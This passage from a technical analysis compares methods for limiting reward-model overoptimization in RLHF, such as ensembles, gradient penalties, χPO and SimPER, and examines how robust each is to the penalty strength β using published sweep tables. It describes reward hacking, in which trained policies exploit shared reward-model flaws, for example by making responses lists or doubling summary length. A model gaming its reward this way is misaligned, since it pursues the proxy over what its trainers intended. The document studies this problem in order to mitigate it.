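| Truncated grid | The best value is the first or last one tested, or the curve is still rising at the edge | The method whose good range is better covered |
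| Different ranges | The curves start and end at different β, with no reason given | The method with the narrower or better-placed range |
| Single seed | No error bars, and neighboring values of β jump up and down | Either |
| Best checkpoint only | No score falls below the starting model, even at β = 0 | Usually the baseline, whose collapses disappear |
| Uncounted settings | λ has one value, with no account of how the researchers found it | The mitigation |
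| Reused labels | The reported peak is identical to the highest score in the sweep | The method with more configurations or a flatter curve |

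## What published sweeps show

Judging a robustness claim requires the gold score at each value of β for both the mitigation and the baseline, but few papers publish these scores. Two 2023 studies of reward model ensembles come closest, although their models are small by current standards.

### A twentyfold difference in β

Coste and colleagues trained a 1.4-billion-parameter policy with PPO, mainly against reward models of 44 million parameters. A 7-billion-parameter reward model provided the gold signal and labeled the training comparisons. In their noisy setting, they flipped a quarter of the labels to roughly match how often human raters disagree.

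Without a KL penalty, the minimum and variance-penalized rules reduced overoptimization but did not stop it. Stopping it required β = 0.01 with these rules and β = 0.2 with a single reward model, even though the single model's final gold score was highest at β = 0.01.

The factor of 20 overstates the difference in robustness. It is the ratio of the β values at which the gold score stops falling during training, whereas a developer cares about the final score.

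The sweep over β is more informative. Both conservative rules matched or beat the single model at every value. Coste and colleagues scored each policy at the end of 3,000 PPO steps, so they could not hide a collapse by picking an earlier checkpoint. In a longer test of 10,000 steps at β = 0.01, the ensembles' gold scores stayed close to their best, which suggests that ensembles also tolerate a badly chosen run length.

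However, the variance-penalized ensemble also had a higher peak. When each method used the β that gave its highest final gold score, answers from the ensemble's policy scored higher than those from the single-model policies 63% of the time with noisy labels and 60% with clean ones. The ensemble's lead at small β therefore reflects both its higher peak and any robustness it adds.

The evidence at each β is also limited. The main comparison averages three PPO seeds, but most of the other PPO curves, including those in the sweep, each come from one seed. The researchers justify this by the low variance they observed.

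Validation loss did not identify the best reward model in the best-of-n experiments. The reward model with the highest validation loss did not lead to overoptimization, while others with lower losses did. Training five reward models and keeping the best one, instead of combining them, would therefore require another way to choose.

The mean rule's best β was 0.01 with clean labels and 0.1 with noisy labels, whereas the best β for the other methods, including the conservative rules, stayed at 0.01. A developer who averaged reward models would therefore have had to retune β when label quality changed.

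### Gold scores by β for two kinds of ensemble

Researchers at Google ran a similar test with human preference data and reached a less favorable conclusion. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five copies of T5, a Google language model, at each of three sizes: 220 million, 770 million and 3 billion parameters. They then fine-tuned each copy five times into a reward model. This let them compare two kinds of ensemble, each with five members:

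- A fine-tuning ensemble combines reward models that started from the same pretrained copy, as in the experiments of Coste and colleagues.
- A pretraining ensemble combines reward models that started from different copies.

They trained policies with PPO for 20,000 steps and scored the last checkpoint with a larger T5 reward model. Their appendix lists this gold score for each β and each size of training reward model. The tables below show the results for the smallest reward models, with the mean rule for both ensembles. The zero point of these scores is arbitrary, and the two tasks have different scales.

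| Dialogue, by β | 0.025 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −0.35 | 1.03 | 1.43 | 0.94 | 0.64 |
| Fine-tuning ensemble | 0.04 | 1.50 | 1.50 | 0.98 | 0.67 |
| Pretraining ensemble | 1.22 | 1.75 | 1.51 | 0.96 | 0.68 |

| Summarization, by β | 0.01 | 0.03 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | −1.78 | −0.46 | −0.40 | −0.78 | −0.97 |
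| Fine-tuning ensemble | −1.31 | −0.46 | −0.39 | −0.79 | −0.96 |
| Pretraining ensemble | −0.82 | −0.34 | −0.37 | −0.78 | −0.96 |

On summarization, the single model and the fine-tuning ensemble have almost exactly the same peak, which is the tie that a robustness claim depends on. All three methods also score nearly the same at high β on both tasks. If an ensemble had only shrunk the rewards, its curve would have shifted along the whole range of β, so the differences at low β are not an effect of reward scale.

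The measures from earlier give the following results, with the near-peak ranges interpolated between the tested values:

| Measure | Single reward model | Fine-tuning ensemble | Pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarization: near-peak range (within 0.1) | factor of 4.6 | factor of 4.6 | factor of 5.2 |
| Summarization: loss at the lowest β | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.47 |
| Summarization: worst loss | 1.39 | 0.92 | 0.62 |
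| Dialogue: near-peak range (within 0.2) | factor of 1.9 | factor of 2.9 | factor of 2.3 |
| Dialogue: loss at the lowest β | 1.78 | 1.46 | 0.53 |
| Dialogue: worst loss | 1.78 | 1.46 | 1.07 |

On summarization, the ensembles hardly widen the range of good β values, but they lose less when β is far too low. On both tasks, the pretraining ensemble loses most at the highest β, where the policy has learned little but has not collapsed.

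The fine-tuning ensemble still gets substantially worse on summarization when the penalty is weak. It scores −0.96 at β = 0.5, where the penalty holds the policy close to the starting model, and −1.31 at β = 0.01. The result also depends on how the ensemble combines its scores. A fine-tuning ensemble that used the median fell to −1.94, which is worse than the single model.

On dialogue, the fine-tuning ensemble scores 1.503 at β = 0.05 and 1.497 at β = 0.1. When two values of β tie like this, the higher one is the safer choice, because halving β from 0.05 lowers the score by 1.46 points, while halving it from 0.1 doesn't lower it at all.

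### Larger reward models

With the 3-billion-parameter reward models, the ensembles' advantage on summarization was now a higher peak. The single model reached 1.73 and the two ensembles 2.36 and 2.37, all at β = 0.01, and none of the three collapsed within the range tested. Because that β was the lowest tested, these sweeps don't show how much the ensembles would help at even lower values.

The best β also moved. For a single reward model, it was:

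| Size of reward model | Summarization | Dialogue |
|---|---|---|
| 220M | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| 770M | 0.03 | 0.05 |
| 3B | 0.01 | 0.025 |

The summarization results are direct evidence that a β tuned for one reward model can be a poor choice for another. Keeping β = 0.1 after switching to the largest reward model would have given a score of 0.79 instead of 1.73.

The ensembles did not solve this problem. If the three sizes are treated as three tasks, the single model is the least sensitive on summarization (without normalization). Its sensitivity score Φ is 0.07, compared with 0.11 for the fine-tuning ensemble and 0.16 for the pretraining ensemble. But the ensembles still did better with one β for all three sizes, averaging 1.10 and 1.20 against the single model's 0.88, because their peaks were much higher. A developer would prefer the ensembles here despite their greater sensitivity.

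### What the ensemble scores leave out

The gold model in these experiments learned from the same human comparisons as the training reward models, so it may share their errors. For the largest reward models, Eisenstein and colleagues therefore also had PaLM 2, another Google language model, judge the responses. PaLM 2's judgments showed more reward hacking than the T5 scores had.

Some errors affected every member of an ensemble, so combining the scores did not prevent them. About 8% of responses in the dialogue data were lists, but after training against a pretraining ensemble, roughly half of the model's responses were lists. Summaries doubled in length.

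Pretraining ensembles are also expensive because they require several separately pretrained models. Most developers start from a single pretrained model, so they can only build the weaker fine-tuning ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues released their 15 pretrained copies of T5, but these would be of little use to someone who wants a reward model based on a much larger language model.

The tables have no error bars. Differences of 0.01 between peaks are too small to interpret, and even the larger gaps at low β could be partly due to chance, since whether a run collapses can depend on its seed.

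### A baseline that was tuned and still lost

Ackermann and colleagues searched over the strength of each regularizer at most model sizes, so their KL baseline was a tuned one. It did not catch up with the gradient penalty. The table gives win rates against reference responses on the AlpacaFarm instructions:

| Policy | Starting model | KL penalty | Reference resets | Gradient penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
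| 0.5B | 12.8% | 16.9% | 17.4% | 18.5% |
| 1.5B | 20.6% | 27.6% | 27.1% | 29.2% |
| 3B | 26.3% | 52.8% | 49.2% | 59.2% |

For the 3-billion-parameter policy, the listed settings are two values of β (0.05 and 0.1) and one of γ, the strength of the gradient penalty. If the lists are complete, the method with less tuning won by 6.4 points, which is good evidence that its peak is higher. But a wider search over β might have narrowed the gap.

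They ran the whole pipeline three times for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy, with a new reward model each time:

| Method | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| KL penalty | 25.1% | 27.6% | 38.5% |
| Reference resets | 22.3% | 27.1% | 42.4% |
| Gradient penalty | 28.3% | 29.2% | 40.2% |

The gradient penalty beat the KL penalty by 3.2, 1.6 and 1.7 points in three runs. Assuming normally distributed differences, the 95% interval for the average runs from about −0.1 to 4.4 points, which does not quite rule out a tie. The KL penalty's win rate varied by 13 points between runs, far more than the gap between the two methods. The quality of the starting model and the reward model mattered much more than the choice of regularizer.

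Reference resets produced larger gains on summarization. They raised the win rate from 62.2% to 78.1% for one 1-billion-parameter model, but for a 1.5-billion-parameter model from another family, they scored 82.0% and the ordinary KL penalty scored 82.5%. For the two model sizes whose grids the paper lists, the baseline's grid had at least as many values of β as the resets' grid, so unequal tuning budgets don't explain the gains.

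None of these numbers measures robustness to β. The AlpacaFarm runs used early stopping based on the win rate during training, which would hide most of the damage from a β that is too low.

### Sensitivity to the gradient penalty's own strength

Ackermann and colleagues describe the gradient penalty as robust to its settings, and they published one small sweep in numbers. For a 1-billion-parameter model on summarization, with one seed per value, the win rates were:

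| γ | 0.0003 | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Win rate | 48.7% | 58.4% | 55.5% | 47.6% |

The starting model won 17.8% of comparisons. Across a 33-fold range of γ, every value tested kept at least 73% of the best gain over that baseline, so the win rate was fairly insensitive to γ. But there is no matching table for β, so the sweep doesn't show that the gradient penalty is easier to set than a KL penalty. In the main summarization experiment, the tuned KL penalty reached 62.2% with this model, higher than any win rate in the sweep, although the runs may have differed in length.

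A gentle curve also helps less if the best value changes a lot between tasks. The best γ was 0.03 for the 1.5-billion-parameter policy on instructions and 0.001 in the summarization sweep. Gradient size depends on the model, so some of this difference may reflect a difference in scale, but a developer who copied γ from one task to the other would still have been off by a factor of 30.

The mathematics experiments are closer to what a developer without a tuning budget would face. The researchers did not tune β or γ for these tasks and borrowed cautious values from their RLHF runs instead:

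| Policy and source of reward | No penalty | KL penalty (β = 0.05) | Gradient penalty (γ = 0.001) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5B, language model as judge | 20.7% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
| 1.5B, language model as judge | 1.9% | 55.5% | 67.8% |
| 0.5B, fixed rules | 52.1% | 44.2% | 56.2% |
| 1.5B, fixed rules | 72.9% | 72.4% | 75.7% |

The borrowed γ worked better than the borrowed β every time. With fixed rules, the smaller policy did worse with the borrowed β than with no penalty. These results support the claim that one configuration works across tasks, but they don't show whether the gradient penalty is more robust to its setting or performs better at its best setting, because nobody tuned β on these tasks to find the KL penalty's best result. The researchers also tried two learning rates for the gradient penalty and kept the better one, so it had some help from tuning.

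### A better guarantee that still depends on β

Choosing a method with a stronger theoretical guarantee doesn't remove the need for tuning, and χPO, the method from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, shows why. It changes DPO by replacing log(π/π₀) in the loss with log(π/π₀) + π/π₀, which amounts to adding a chi-squared divergence to the KL penalty. This divergence grows with the square of π/π₀, so it strongly penalizes making a rare response common.

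In the earlier example, a flaw in the reward model gave a one-in-a-million nonsense response 2 extra points. With β = 0.1, the optimal policy under a KL penalty multiplied the response's odds by 485 million. With the chi-squared term, the ratio z = π/π₀ for the response satisfies z + log z = 1 + 2/0.1, which gives z ≈ 18, so the response remains very rare, at about 18 in a million.

The guarantee limits how far the trained policy can fall short of a good comparison policy. Apart from constants and a term that doesn't involve β, the limit is

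β · C + ε²/β

where C measures how poorly the data covers the comparison policy's responses, and ε² shrinks in proportion to 1/n for n comparisons. The first term is the bias from holding the policy back, and the second is the harm from overoptimization. Their sum is smallest at β = ε/√C.

If β is wrong by a factor of k in either direction, the sum grows by a factor of (k + 1/k)/2. An error of a factor of two multiplies the sum by 1.25, and an error of a factor of ten multiplies it by about 5. Quadrupling the data halves the best β. A developer can account for the amount of data, but C depends on a good policy that they don't yet have, so in practice they still have to search for β.

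The formula bounds the worst-case loss but does not predict the loss in a typical run. χPO may well be less sensitive to tuning than DPO in practice, but showing this would require a sweep.

### Losses without hyperparameters

Some newer methods are claimed to make tuning unnecessary. Like DPO, they train directly on comparisons, so their results are only indirect evidence about the exploitation of a learned reward model.

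*SimPER* (Xiao, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) proposes a loss with neither β nor a reference model. The loss is p for the rejected response minus p for the preferred one, where p is the geometric mean of the probabilities the policy gives to a response's tokens. The gradient of p is p times the gradient of log p, so the push against a rejected response fades as that response becomes unlikely. This may make training more stable than with DPO.

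The SimPER loss still has an implicit strength. One could replace p with p^β and tune β, but SimPER fixes β at 1, which may be a good default. Developers still have to choose the learning rate and the length of training, which are the main limits on how far the policy moves without a reference model.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* takes a different approach with its method, RMiPO. It builds on SimPO, in which the preferred response must beat the rejected one by a margin γ (unrelated to the γ of the gradient penalty). RMiPO sets this margin separately for each pair:

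γ = γ_min + (γ_max − γ_min) · exp(−max(0, Δ))

Here Δ compares how much the prompt raises the probability of each response. The margin shrinks when the prompt clearly favors the preferred response and stays large otherwise. The method replaces one margin with two limits and keeps β. According to its paper, β must still be in a reasonable range, and the aim is to avoid manual tuning for each task, not to reduce the number of settings.

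The table shows win rates on AlpacaEval 2, a set of instructions with a language model as judge, after a correction for response length:

| Method | Mistral 7B base | Mistral 7B instruct | Llama 3 8B base | Llama 3 8B instruct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 15.1% | 26.8% | 18.2% | 40.3% |
| SimPO | 21.5% | 32.1% | 22.0% | 44.7% |
| SimPER | 22.4% | 37.8% | 25.2% | 48.5% |
| RMiPO | 22.3% | 38.1% | 25.2% | 49.1% |

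Xiao and colleagues write that they tuned every baseline thoroughly. If so, SimPER beat a well-tuned SimPO by 0.9 to 5.7 points with no hyperparameters in its loss to tune. SimPER would then offer better peak performance as well as easier tuning, which would be valuable even to a developer with a large tuning budget. SimPER and RMiPO are within 0.6 points on all four models, effectively a tie.

Tuning budgets are harder to compare in the RMiPO paper. It reports extensive tuning of each baseline, but all 84 of its AlpacaEval 2 and MT-Bench scores for DPO, SimPO, SimPER and four other methods are identical to those in the SimPER paper. Separate training runs would be very unlikely to produce identical scores, so these were probably copied from the earlier paper. If so, the baselines were tuned only for earlier work, and may have received more or less tuning than RMiPO.

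Both papers include sweeps of older methods. Xiao and colleagues varied SimPO's margin on several models, and the RMiPO paper varied β for DPO and both settings for SimPO on one model. In the DPO sweep, only β = 0.01 did well, and some other values produced models that scored lower than the starting model. But both papers scored their sweeps with MT-Bench, a small set of conversations that GPT-4 rates from 1 to 10, and both say elsewhere that it separates methods poorly. Some of the apparent sensitivity may therefore be noise in the ratings.

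Neither paper's main text has the corresponding sweep for its own method. The natural hyperparameters to sweep would be the learning rate for SimPER, and β and the two margin limits for RMiPO. The RMiPO paper says that its method degrades more gracefully than fixed-margin methods when β is extreme, and such a sweep would show by how much.

A training run took 6.17 hours with SimPO, 6.75 with RMiPO and 6.92 with SimPER. Over about 11 runs, RMiPO's extra time adds up to one more SimPO run. RMiPO is worth that extra time if it removes the need to search over several margins for each new model.

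### How much robustness is worth at equal peak

In most of these studies the mitigation had a higher peak, so they can't show what robustness is worth by itself. The smallest reward models of Eisenstein and colleagues are the main exception. Their scores also allow a tuning curve based on real numbers. The table gives the expected advantage of each ensemble over a single reward model when a developer tries values of β at random from the five shown earlier, without repeats, and keeps the best:

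| Values of β tried | Summarization: fine-tuning ensemble | Summarization: pretraining ensemble | Dialogue: fine-tuning ensemble | Dialogue: pretraining ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.49 |
| 2 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.18 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.19 | 0.36 |
| 5 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.07 | 0.32 |

On summarization with the fine-tuning ensemble, the peaks tie, and a second trial removes the whole advantage. The ensemble's robustness saved only one training run and the gold labels needed to identify the better of two policies. In the other three columns, part of the advantage remains after all five trials because the ensemble's peak is higher.

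A good default would have worked as well as a second trial. The single model reached its best score on both tasks at β = 0.1, where neither ensemble beat it by more than 0.08. But this default suits only the smallest reward model. With the largest one, keeping β = 0.1 lowered the single model's summarization score by 0.94 points and the two ensembles' scores by 1.28 and 1.40.

Ensembles therefore help only when β is too low. This tends to happen when a developer switches to a weaker reward model and keeps the old β, and an ensemble then limits the damage. If the new reward model is better, the old β tends to be too high, and every method loses a substantial part of the possible gain. Developers usually replace reward models with better ones, so setting β too high may be the more common mistake.
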